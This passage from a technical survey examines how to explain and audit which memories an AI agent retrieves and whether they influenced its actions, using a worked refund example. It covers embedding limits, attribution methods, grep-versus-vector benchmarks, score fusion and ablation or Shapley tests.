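With $\gamma$ at 0.1, a search that can return any 10 of 10,000 texts needs embeddings with at least 33 dimensions, and one that can return any 1,000 of a million needs at least 3,296. The encoders that Zhao and colleagues tested have between 384 and 4,096 dimensions, which is well above the minimum for an agent that fetches a handful of memories.

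The number of dimensions actually needed is higher than the bound. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder, until every pair of texts was the top two results for some query. For 100 texts, the bound is 4 dimensions, but this procedure needed more than 18. They fitted a curve to small cases of this kind and estimated from it that 512 dimensions would fail at about 500,000 texts and 4,096 at about 250 million.

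The LIMIT dataset puts the problem into plain language. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things a person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing. Two documents answer each query, and the queries cover nearly all the possible pairs of 46 of the documents. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in the first 100 results. Even when the collection held only those 46 documents, the best encoder placed fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two results.

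These failures do not show that the encoders had too few dimensions. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-document version into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, and they acknowledge that the encoders must have other weaknesses. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also notes that Weller and colleagues' theorem does not imply that LIMIT needs a large dimension. S and colleagues cite an older result that $2k+1$ dimensions, here five, are enough to put the right two documents first for every query.

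The five-dimension result is weaker than it sounds because it allows the right documents to score only minutely higher than the others. For 50,000 documents, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues derive from this construction is about $7\times10^{-21}$, which is below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Their more useful main theorem shows that the dimension needed for the widest possible margin is proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, so it grows very slowly with the size of the store.

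S and colleagues attribute encoders' low scores on LIMIT to a mismatch between its long lists and the texts encoders are trained on. Further training on LIMIT-like examples raised the share of correct documents in the top ten results from about 1% to about 40%. Weller and colleagues had tried the same remedy, reached only 2.8%, and concluded that a mismatch was not the cause. The two results need not conflict, because Weller and colleagues trained on different attributes from those in the test, whereas S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random.

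Wikum and colleagues offer a way to separate the two explanations by holding the stored vectors fixed and searching, for each query, for any query vector that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, such vectors could have retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, while the encoders' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than half. Even after training that fitted the LIMIT training queries perfectly, Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries. The search uses the right answers, so it shows what the stored vectors make possible, but not whether an encoder could learn to produce such query vectors. They also prove that a query encoder can be infeasible to learn from aggregate statistics of the training data, but they constructed the task for the proof, and the same encoder is easy to learn from individual examples.

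The evidence from product search is less clear. Based on manual analysis, *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed searches to insufficient dimension. But a person reading a failed search can't tell whether the dimension was too small or the encoder misplaced the query. The paper also reports that the hardest tenth of queries needed 256 of the 384 available coordinates, which suggests that recall levelled off before the coordinates ran out.

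An overseer can use the same test on a single missing memory. In the example, the query vector (3, 0, 1) would rank M1 and M2 first, with 0.904 each against 0.843 for M5. The agent could therefore have retrieved the refund and the supervisor rule together from the stored vectors, but the encoder's placement of "late parcel" prevented it. No rewording of the query would have retrieved M4 as well.

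### Attributing a match to pairs of words

The most direct explanation of M5's match would be a table with a row for each word of the query, a column for each word of M5, and each pair's contribution to the score in the cells. Early attribution methods assigned importance to the parts of one input, which does not fit a model that compares two. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) developed a version for pairs of texts compared by a Siamese encoder, which applies the same network to both.

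The method starts from a blank reference made of filler tokens and moves in small steps from its token vectors to those of the real text. At each step it computes how sensitive every number in the embedding is to every token, and then it averages these sensitivities. After doing this for both texts, it combines the two sets into a contribution $A_{ij}$ for token $i$ of one text and token $j$ of the other. If $e(a)$ and $e(b)$ are the embeddings,

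$$e(a)\cdot e(b)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}A_{ij}$$

The equation is exact for infinitely many steps. With finitely many, anyone can measure the error by comparing the table's total with the score. For their best model, the error was about 0.005 with 50 steps when they started from the token vectors at layer 9. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and the layers nearest the input words had not begun to converge after 2,500. At layer 9, each token's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so part of the contribution listed for "slow" could come from "delivery".

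Möller and colleagues call the attributions provably correct because they add up to the score. The matching sum shows that the table accounts for the whole score, but not that each cell is right, since adding 0.1 to one cell and subtracting it from another would leave the sum unchanged. The cells also depend on the choice of reference and of the path from it. It would be useful to also apply Jacovi and Goldberg's erasure test to the words with the largest contributions.

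The exact method also required changing the encoder and training it further. The best adjusted model agreed slightly less well with human similarity ratings, with a rank correlation of 85.9 out of 100 instead of 87.6. More importantly, the table explains the adjusted model's score, even though the original model may have retrieved the memory. A follow-up, *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), offers an exact version that keeps the original accuracy and an approximate one for unmodified encoders. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), the approximate tables correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. This supports using them to find broad patterns, but a correlation across many tables does not guarantee that any single cell is accurate.

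The follow-up used these tables to show that the encoders mostly ignore negation and give more weight to words that the two texts share. A memory that reads "Refund not approved for late parcel" could therefore match a query about approved refunds almost as well as a memory that records an approval.

These word-pair explanations are also hard to shorten without making them inaccurate. In the 2023 study, the largest 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The deviation was this large because many contributions are negative and cancel others. To get it below 5 points, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs. "Late parcel" and M5 form 16 word pairs, so by that standard a reliable explanation would include about 13 of them. A screen that highlights only "late" and "slow" would be easier to read but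 could mislead readers about how the score arose.

Later work extends the idea to encoders that compare images with text. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, attribute the similarity score to pairs of caption words and image regions. The more recent *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* uses game theory to estimate how much two parts of the inputs contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. It fits these values by regression, so they are estimates even when they add up to the score.

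### Scores with readable parts

Another approach is to choose a search method whose score already consists of readable parts. ColBERT, a design from 2020, keeps one vector for every token and compares texts by late interaction. For each query token it finds the most similar token in the memory, and it adds up these best similarities:

$$S(q,m)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;q_i\cdot m_j$$

Suppose that "late" is closest to "slow" in M5, with a similarity of 0.8, and "parcel" is closest to "delivery", with 0.7. The score is 1.5, and the manager can see exactly which pairs produced it. This explanation involves no estimation, and she can check it by recomputing the maxima. But each token's vector depends on the whole text, so the explanation doesn't show why "late" matches "slow". If she deletes "slow" from M5, the other vectors in M5 change too, so she can't get the new score by replacing just one pair.

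Late interaction also improves retrieval in some settings. In Wikum and colleagues' tests, a trained late-interaction model retrieved 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT queries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* shows that representing some patterns of relevance takes exponentially more numbers with a single vector than with a set of vectors. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that neither such constructions nor synthetic benchmarks establish that late interaction is better at every task.

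M5 needs more storage and computation because it uses a vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. To save time, PLAID uses cluster centres to discard most candidates before the full comparison, and MUVERA replaces each set of vectors with a single vector that approximates the score. With either method, the table of best pairs explains the final ranking but not why a memory was left out of it.

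SPLADE, a method from 2021, represents a text as a vector in which each coordinate is the weight of a named term from a fixed vocabulary. Terms that the text does not contain can also receive weights. M5 might receive a weight of 0.5 for "late" and 0.4 for "parcel". If the query has weights of 1.2 and 1.5 for the same terms, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. As in BM25, the score is an exact sum of the terms' contributions, and the manager can set a weight to zero and recalculate. She cannot tell from the weights why the network associated M5 with "late". The association is sometimes a sensible synonym and sometimes only a pattern from the training data, so the terms are firm evidence about the score but weaker evidence about the memory's meaning.

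*No More K-means* (2026) combines the two ideas by giving each token a sparse code, in which only a few coordinates are active (32 in its tests). On LIMIT, its first five results included 78.6% of the right documents, 6.8 percentage points more than a later version of ColBERT. These results measure retrieval quality, not interpretability. A coordinate that is active for few texts is easier to study than one that is active for all of them, but unlike SPLADE's terms, it has no name.

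### Looking inside the encoder

Sparse autoencoders apply a similar idea to encoders that already exist. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding $x$ from a long list of directions $d_i$, of which it may use only a few at a time:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

The strengths $a_i$ are mostly zero, and $b$ is a constant vector. To name a direction, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they share. If texts about late parcels, slow deliveries and missed trains activate a direction, its label might be "delay". The overseer could then learn that "late parcel" and M5 match partly because both activate the "delay" direction.

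This explanation is more approximate than a SPLADE score. The rebuilt vector differs from the original in ways that can affect the ranking. The directions are usually not at right angles, so the similarity includes terms for pairs of different directions as well as for shared ones. The label summarises examples and may be wrong for the text in question. A developer can check the effect of rebuilding by comparing search results from the rebuilt and original vectors. To test the label, she can remove the "delay" direction from the query's vector and see whether memories about delays fall in the ranking while others stay where they were. Without such a test, a convincing label is only plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

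Circuit studies examine how a neural ranker computes its score. In a typical experiment, the researcher runs the ranker on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a memory containing the word "slow" and the same memory with "blue" in its place. The researcher then copies the output of one internal component from the first run into the second and measures how much this reverses the drop in score between the two runs. If copying a few components reverses most of the drop, they form a candidate circuit for recognising delays.

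The change in the score is an exact measurement for that pair of inputs. To support the broader claim that these components "match synonyms", researchers need to test them on new words and new memories, and check that disabling them makes the matching worse. Even a well-tested circuit explains only one type of comparison, not the whole score of M5. Such studies are more useful to a developer who suspects a systematic fault, such as the neglect of negation, than to a manager who has to explain one refund.

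### Memories stored only as vectors

All these explanations assume that the overseer can read the memory. Sometimes only its vector remains, for example when the developer deletes the text of M5 but leaves its entry in the search index. The vector can still take a place in the top k, but nobody can tell from the numbers (2, 1, 2) that the memory was about a refund.

Anyone with a stored vector and access to the encoder that produced it can test guesses about the original text by encoding a candidate sentence and comparing the two vectors. Identical text should give a cosine similarity of 1, apart from rounding. A more powerful method trains a second network to generate text from embeddings. The network's first guess is encoded and compared with the stored vector, then revised to reduce the difference. This can recover much of the wording of short texts, and sometimes all of it. Developers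 should therefore not treat a vector index as anonymous, and fulfilling a customer's deletion request requires removing the vector as well as the text.

Recovering text from a vector is much less dependable as evidence of what a memory said. A long text is encoded in the same number of coordinates as a short one, and anything beyond the encoder's length limit is lost. Rounding the numbers to save space removes more detail. If two texts have almost the same vector, comparing vectors can't show which one was stored. Encoders tend to represent negation poorly, so "the supervisor approved the refund" and "the supervisor did not approve the refund" may have almost the same vector. A decoder might recover the topic, the supervisor and the refund but still get the approval wrong.

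## Comparing the two kinds of lookup

Matches from keyword lookup are easier to explain than matches from nearest-neighbour search. Whether developers should prefer keyword lookup for that reason depends on how much the explanations help an overseer and how much accuracy is lost by using it.

### The argument for readable lookup

*Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) describes a memory system designed for audits and makes a strong claim for it. For any response, a compliance officer, a researcher or the user can find out what the system retrieved, by which query, with what weights and why. Its developers say they know of no embedding-based system that allows this. The case for preferring readable lookup has three premises:

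1. An overseer can check why a readable lookup returned a memory.
2. Checking matches improves oversight.
3. Readable lookup costs little accuracy.

The premise about checking is true of a single keyword match, since anyone with the query and the store can recompute M1's BM25 score word by word. But embedding systems come closer to being checkable in this way than MOSS's developers acknowledge. A log can record the query, the memories and their similarity scores, and lacks only a reason in words. Keyword lookup is also only partly explained when the agent writes the query, because the match doesn't show why the agent chose those words.

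Readable matches are most clearly useful for repairs. The manager can add "late" and "parcel" to the supervisor rule, M2, and know in advance that the search will find it. With embeddings, she would have to reword M2, encode it again and check where it ranks.

There is less evidence that readable matches improve oversight in general. Zeng and colleagues found that when their agent searched repeatedly for the same information, logical queries returned results that overlapped less than those from a search that also used embeddings, and recovered from failure more often. But the reader in their experiment was a language model, and a manager might not benefit similarly. A direct test would be to show two groups of people the same agent failures, one group with matched words and the other with similarity scores, and count how many in each group found and fixed the responsible memory.

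Readable matches could also mislead, because a manager may take "matched 'late' and 'parcel'" as the reason for the refund.

### Grep against vector search

The largest set of comparisons on the accuracy premise comes from Sen and colleagues. They used 116 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark to compare agents limited to grep with agents limited to vector search, their term for nearest-neighbour search over embeddings. They tested ten model-harness pairs, drawn from five models and four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's loop and tools. Depending on the condition, the search tool either put its results straight into the context or wrote them to a file that the agent had to open or search.

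| Harness and model | Vector, in context | Grep, in context | Vector, in a file | Grep, in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 93.1% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| Chronos, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Chronos, GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 89.7% | 75.0% | 87.1% |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 91.4% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 86.2% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
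| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 68.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0% | 55.2% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 93.1% | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.2% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 68.1% |
| Average | 72.5% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 72.5% |

With results in the context, grep beat vector search in all ten pairs. Its widest lead was 86.2% to 62.9%, or 27 questions, and its narrowest was 76.7% to 75.0%, or two questions. With results in a file, vector search won in five pairs, and Codex's score with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. On average, moving the results to a file hardly affected vector search but removed grep's entire lead. Sen and colleagues suggest that some agents failed to open the file, use what they found and try again. If so, grep's advantage depends on how the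 harness delivers the results as well as on how grep finds them.

With 116 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so most of the individual gaps are uncertain. It is harder to attribute to chance that the same kind of lookup scored higher in all ten pairs, although the pairs share the same questions and so are not independent.

The comparison also depends on which vector search Sen and colleagues used. Theirs included a reranker, a second model that rescores the first results, which should have favoured vector search. But they name neither the encoder nor the reranker. On retrieval from past conversations, the encoders that Zhao and colleagues tested scored between 41.18 and 59.60 out of 100. Adding a reranker to one encoder raised its score from 50.80 to between 56.08 and 66.42, depending on the reranker. A weak encoder or reranker could explain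 much of grep's lead.

Some of the grep runs may also have included results from embedding search. Sen and colleagues' own harness, Chronos, puts embedding results in the context before the agent begins, and they mention no exception for grep-only runs. This probably does not explain grep's lead, because the lead averaged 11.2 points in Chronos and 11.4 in the other harnesses, for which they describe no such step. But the 93.1% score in Chronos may reflect grep and embedding search combined.

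Their second experiment makes the result less certain. It varied the number of irrelevant conversations, and its largest setting used the complete histories, as the first experiment did. This time vector search led in five of nine pairs. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and grep answered 20 more questions correctly than in the first experiment. Grep still had the higher average, 83.6% to 79.0%, but without the two Claude Code pairs, vector search led by 85.0% to 82.4%. Some of the reported scores also cannot come from a single run. One is 89.3%, but 103 correct answers out of 116 make 88.8% and 104 make 89.7%. Sen and colleagues do not explain these discrepancies.

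They also do not claim that grep is better in general. LongMemEval questions are often about exact dates, counts and stated preferences, which are easy to find with a literal search. When preparing the data, they also added extracted events with normalised dates, which may have made such searches even easier.

### Smaller differences in closer comparisons

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) kept the model and memory system fixed and changed only the search available to the agent. It used all 500 LongMemEval questions.

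| Search | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and lexical search | 95.2% | 476 |
| Embeddings only | 94.0% | 470 |
| Grep only | 93.6% | 468 |
| Lexical search only (BM25 with tolerance for misspellings) | 93.4% | 467 |

The best and worst single methods differ by only three questions, and the simplest method, grep without ranking, beat full lexical search by one question. Zhu and Wu conclude that embeddings and lexical search complement each other. This is plausible, but they ran each version once, and the standard error of a score at this level is about one percentage point. They also write that all three restricted versions beat the strongest competing system, but their own results list that system at 94.87%, higher than any of the three.

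The small differences may partly reflect what the agent was searching. A language model had organised the conversations into dated events, a graph of people and projects, and summary documents. The agent could search each of these repeatedly and open the original text. A readable match in such a system may therefore be with wording that a model generated.

Zeng and colleagues compared two agents that followed the same procedure and differed only in the search tool. On a large Wikipedia collection, a judging model accepted 71.7% of the answers from the agent with logical queries and 71.6% from the agent that also used embeddings. On smaller collections, the figures were 78.4% and 80.7%. Nearly all of that gap came from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require chaining several facts, where logical queries scored 59.5% and the combined search 66.2%. The index for logical search was also faster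 to build, taking 1.3 hours for the large collection instead of 52.

In all these experiments an agent could revise its searches. Zhao and colleagues also tested BM25 without an agent, with a single query for each task, and its performance depended on the type of memory:

| Type of memory | BM25 | Range of the 30 encoders | Encoders that beat BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events | 66.11 | 52.08–70.89 | 8 |
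| Past conversations | 43.91 | 41.18–59.60 | 28 |
| Tools and past task experience | 51.28 | 51.77–63.43 | 30 |

M1 and M5 are lessons from past tasks, the type on which BM25 did worse than every encoder. This fits the refund example, where word matching cannot find M5 from the query "late parcel". Readable lookup therefore loses little accuracy when a capable agent can try several queries, but it can lose a lot when the software searches once with the customer's own words.

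### Reading a long search

The accuracy premise is strongest for agents that search many times, but their searches are harder to check than a single query. Zhao and colleagues' test of grep shows how much accuracy and ease of checking can differ. They gave a language model a terminal and asked it to find memories in LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, for 840 questions that needed information from one session and 280 that needed information from several. The scores again run from 0 to 100 and measure how well each method ranks the relevant memories.

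| Method | One session | Several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | 50.92 | 36.31 |
| Small encoder and small reranker | 70.95 | 50.78 |
| Agent with grep | 75.94 | 58.52 |

The agent with grep did best, but it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them at a time. The encoder has half a billion parameters, and the reranker uses about a quarter of a billion. Zhao and colleagues did not give the large model an embedding search, so their test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from grep and how much from the model.

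The agent used an average of 80,300 tokens for a question about one session, with a limit of 12 turns, and 208,600 for a question about several, with a limit of 16. Each question cost only 0.02 to 0.04 yuan, but an overseer would need about four hours to read 80,300 tokens, which is about 60,000 words at the usual three quarters of a word per token. There may be much less to read, because a model typically processes the whole context again at every turn, and Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they counted the repeated text. If they did, and the agent took 12 turns of equal length, the search would contain about 12,000 tokens of distinct text, which takes about 40 minutes to read.

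An overseer would normally read only part of it. She could start with the pattern that found M1, check that it matches, and then read the other patterns to see what the agent looked for and what it never tried. That might take a few minutes. Zeng and colleagues' agent averaged only 3.77 searches per question, so a readable search does not have to be long.

Even a short list of search patterns explains only part of the result. In Zhao and colleagues' test, grep found matching lines, but the model decided which memories to return and in what order. If it ranked M1 first and left out M2, the patterns would show whether the model had come across M2, but not why it left M2 out. The large model acted as a reranker, and its judgement is no easier to inspect than a reranker's score.

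### Scores that combine several signals

Many systems use both kinds of lookup or add other signals to them. Generative Agents, the 2023 design that popularised the approach, adds up relevance, importance and recency. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the query and the memory. Importance is a language model's rating of the memory from 1 to 10, made when the agent stores it. Recency falls with the time since the agent last retrieved the memory. Because the three have different scales, the system first stretches each one to run from 0 for the lowest memory to 1 for the highest:

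$$S(m)=\tilde r(m)+\tilde\imath(m)+\tilde t(m),\qquad \tilde x=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

Here $r$ is relevance, $i$ is importance and $t$ is recency. In the refund example, the cosines from the nearest-neighbour search give the relevance values below. The importance ratings (7 for M1 and M5, 9 for M2, 4 for M4 and 2 for M3) and the recency values are invented.

| Memory | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Sum |
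|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5: slow delivery, top marks | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 2.23 |
| M1: late parcel, five stars | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.21 |
| M4: carrier delays | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| M2: supervisor rule | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| M3: prefers email | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The manager can read this sum exactly and test it by leaving out one column at a time. Without relevance, the top three memories stay the same, so she doesn't need to understand the embeddings to explain this selection. Without recency, the supervisor rule (M2) scores 1.25 and replaces M4, which scores 1.04. She can therefore tell that the rule was missing because the agent hadn't retrieved it for a long time. This also points to a design flaw, since a rule that the agent rarely retrieves becomes steadily harder to retrieve.

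Some columns are easier to interpret than others. The manager can check recency against the retrieval times. She can see the importance rating but not why the model gave it, and relevance is as hard to interpret as the embeddings it is computed from.

Stretching the scales makes each value depend on the lowest and highest in the store, so deleting one memory can change how the others rank. Suppose the manager deletes M3, the irrelevant note about email. M2 now has the lowest relevance and M4 the lowest importance, so the other values shift. M1's sum becomes 2.10 and M5's 2.09, which moves M1 into first place, although neither memory has changed. To reconstruct an old ranking, an auditor therefore needs the weights and the minimum and maximum of each signal at the time.

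Reciprocal rank fusion avoids stretching because it uses only ranks. Zhu and Wu and Zeng and colleagues both use the same constant, 60:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(m)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}_\ell(m)}$$

The sum runs over the lists $\ell$ that contain the memory. For "late parcel", the keyword list contains only M1, while the embedding list has M1 first and M5 second. M1 scores 1/61 + 1/61 ≈ 0.0328 and M5 scores 1/62 ≈ 0.0161. The manager can see that M5's whole score comes from the embedding list and that both methods retrieved M1.

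Fusion discards the gaps between the memories' original scores, so the manager cannot tell from the fused score whether M1 beat M5 narrowly or easily. It also favours memories that appear on both lists over those that rank high on only one. A memory in 60th place on both lists scores 2/120 ≈ 0.0167, more than the 1/61 ≈ 0.0164 of a memory that comes first on one list and is missing from the other. In a large store, M5 could lose its place to memories that rank only moderately well by both methods. Zhu and Wu's system can then rerank the fused results, after which the fused scores explain only which memories reached the reranker.

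### What an auditor can check

These explanations are available later only if the system saves the necessary records. Ding and colleagues found that research on auditing agent memory is sparse and shallow. They warn that if a system does not record where its memories came from and how it used them, an auditor can inspect only the current store and must guess which memory caused an action. Wang and colleagues found that all the memory systems they reviewed support writing and retrieval, but none fully supports handling conflicts between memories or verifying claims against evidence.

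The table covers only why a system selected a memory, not whether the memory influenced the agent.

| Design | Why a memory matched | Why another memory is missing | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword lookup with a fixed query | Exact contribution of each word or field | Missing words, a filter or a lower score | Query, store and word counts at the time |
| Keyword search by the agent | Exact for each query, but not why the agent wrote it or preferred one result | The queries missed it, or the model saw it and passed over it | Every query and its results, in order |
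| Nearest-neighbour search | Exact similarity score, with only approximate reasons in words | A lower score or an error in approximate search | Query, vectors, encoder version and index settings |
| Weighted sum of signals | Exact contribution of each signal, though a signal may itself be opaque | The signals that lowered its total | Signal values, weights and scaling ranges |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | Exact contribution of each list | A low position in the lists or absence from them | Each list, the constant and any reranking scores |

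## Testing whether a retrieved memory influenced an output

The agent had M1, M4 and M5 in its context when it issued the refund. Whether any of them influenced that decision depends on what the agent would have done without them.

Wang and colleagues noted that a memory can cause an action without supporting it. A memory can also support a statement that the agent would have made without it. Suppose the agent also told the customer that parcels in the north are running late. M4 supports this sentence, but the agent might have written it anyway if its tracking tool had reported the same delay. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term corroborative attribution for finding the sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution for finding the sources that caused it. If a model misreads a fact in its context and makes a false statement, the context may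 not support the statement, but contributive attribution should still identify the misread fact.

Llama-3-8B, a small open model, judged the correctness of its own answers substantially better when it saw only the most influential sources instead of the whole context. Similarly, the manager could first establish that M1 influenced the refund and then ask whether M1 was a good reason for it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

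Let $N$ be the set of retrieved memories, and let $v(S)$ be the probability that the agent issues the refund when its context contains only the memories in $S$ and is otherwise unchanged. A memory $i$ is necessary to the extent that removing it makes the refund less likely, and sufficient to the extent that adding it on its own makes the refund more likely:

$$\mathrm{nec}(i)=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),\qquad \mathrm{suf}(i)=v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$$

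Ablation means removing a memory and running or scoring the model again. Testing whether each of $k$ memories is necessary takes $k+1$ conditions, one with all the memories and $k$ that each leave out one memory. Testing whether each is sufficient takes another $k+1$, one with no memories and $k$ that each include only one. For the three memories in the refund case, these eight conditions cover every possible combination.

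The simplest way to estimate $v(S)$ is to run the agent many times and count the refunds. This works with any model the overseer can run, but the estimate is noisy. If the true probability of a refund is 0.9 with M1 and 0.8 without it, 100 runs of each give an expected difference of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

Alternatively, the overseer can give the model each version of the context together with the recorded output, and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the output's tokens. This takes one pass per version and no sampling, but the model provider must return probabilities for text the overseer supplies. The result also applies only to the output's exact wording, even though the agent could have issued the same refund with a differently formatted payment call.

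The overseer also has to decide where the output begins. ContextCite can score a single statement while keeping the earlier part of the response fixed. If that earlier part includes "I'll refund the customer", the payment call will remain likely whichever memories she removes. To test M1, she has to include that sentence in the output she scores.

She should also remove M1 from the context rather than from the store. If she deleted it from the store, top-k retrieval would replace it with the next-closest memory, which was M2, the supervisor rule, in the embedding example. If the refund then disappeared, she could not tell whether removing M1 or adding M2 had caused the change.

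The overseer can also alter a memory instead of deleting it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests each candidate memory in three conditions before the agent answers: without the memory, with it, and with an altered version. For example, the overseer could change "five stars" in M1 to "one star". If refunds became rarer, the rating must have mattered, not just the mention of a refund.

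Two responses may also differ by chance. *ConMem* (2026) generates one response with a memory and one without it, then judges separately how good the responses are and whether the memory materially changed the response. If it judged only quality, a response that happened to be worse could look like evidence of a harmful memory. This helps, but a single pair doesn't show how much responses vary when the memory stays the same. Generating several responses with the memory and several without it would measure that variation.

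### Two memories with the same lesson

Ablating one memory at a time fails to detect their influence when two memories have the same effect. Suppose the probability of a refund is 0.9 if the context contains M1, M5 or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither, while M4 makes no difference. When both M1 and M5 are present, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there. An overseer who tested only necessity would conclude that no memory influenced the refund, even though M1 and M5 together raised its probability by 0.8.

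The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this error. It imagines adding the memories one at a time and averages what each one contributes over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of memories in $S$. M1 adds 0.8 when it comes before M5 and nothing when it comes after. Each case occurs in half the orders, so M1's Shapley value is 0.4. M5's is also 0.4, and M4's is zero. The values always add up to the total effect, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, which is 0.8 in this example.

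The Shapley value doesn't tell the manager which memories to delete, however. Compare the refund case with one in which the agent issues refunds only if it has read both M1 and M5:

| | Both | Only M1 | Only M5 | Neither | Necessity of M1 | Sufficiency of M1 | Shapley value of M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either memory is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The agent needs both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

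The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but the manager has to delete both memories in the first and only one in the second. When there are only a few memories, she would learn more from the probabilities for each combination of memories than from a single score per memory.

Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of memories, or $2^k$ conditions for $k$ memories. That is 8 conditions for three memories, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore considers the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step of its method assumes that the documents are independent, which it acknowledges is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. Developers can also estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in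 which memories can be added, though this introduces some sampling error.

*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids the repeated runs by measuring how well each source supports the answer instead of how much it influenced the answer. It was designed to divide credit fairly between the sources of an AI search engine's answer. A language model splits the answer into key points, and each source receives a score for how well it supports each point. The value of a set of sources for a point is the highest score in the set. If M1 supports a point with a score of 0.9 and M5 with 0.6, M1 adds 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, for an average of 0.6. M5 gets 0.3. These values are exact and quick to compute once the scores exist, but a memory that the model never used could still receive a large share of the credit.

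### Linear surrogates

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduced the number of conditions by fitting a simple formula to a sample of them. ContextCite divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and removes a random half of them on average. It then computes the probability $f$ of the original response, and repeats this with other random selections. A regression finds the weights $w_i$ that best fit

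$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights are the attribution scores. The left side is the logit of the probability, which can take any value, whereas a linear formula fitted to the probability itself could predict values below 0 or above 1.

The regression, called LASSO, penalises non-zero weights. It works well when only a few sources matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true. In one of their examples, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. Testing a refund agent with three memories doesn't require this shortcut, but testing an agent that reads dozens of long memories might.

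The formula adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent the redundancy of M1 and M5 exactly. Fitted to their four combinations without the LASSO penalty, it gives each memory a weight of 2.20 and makes these predictions:

| Memories in the context | Actual probability of a refund | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| M1 and M5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One of them | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

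The weights correctly identify both memories as influential. But they also suggest that deleting one would reduce the number of refunds, which is false.

To test attribution scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also removed random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted the ranking of the resulting probabilities. With 32 ablations, their method, ContextCite, matched or beat the alternatives on question answering and news summaries with two small models. It also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Such instructions are relatively easy to identify because they have a strong effect and no other source repeats them.

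### Agentic attribution

An agent's action follows a sequence of messages, thoughts, tool results and memories. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed agentic attribution, a method for analyzing such sequences. They illustrate it with a case much like the refund example. Methods that search for the step where an agent failed would find nothing, because no step produced an error. However, this case was not among the trajectories they tested.

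The first stage looks for the step that made the action likely. It divides the trajectory into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, each of which is one observation or one action by the agent. It then reveals them to the model one by one and scores the final action $a$ each time:

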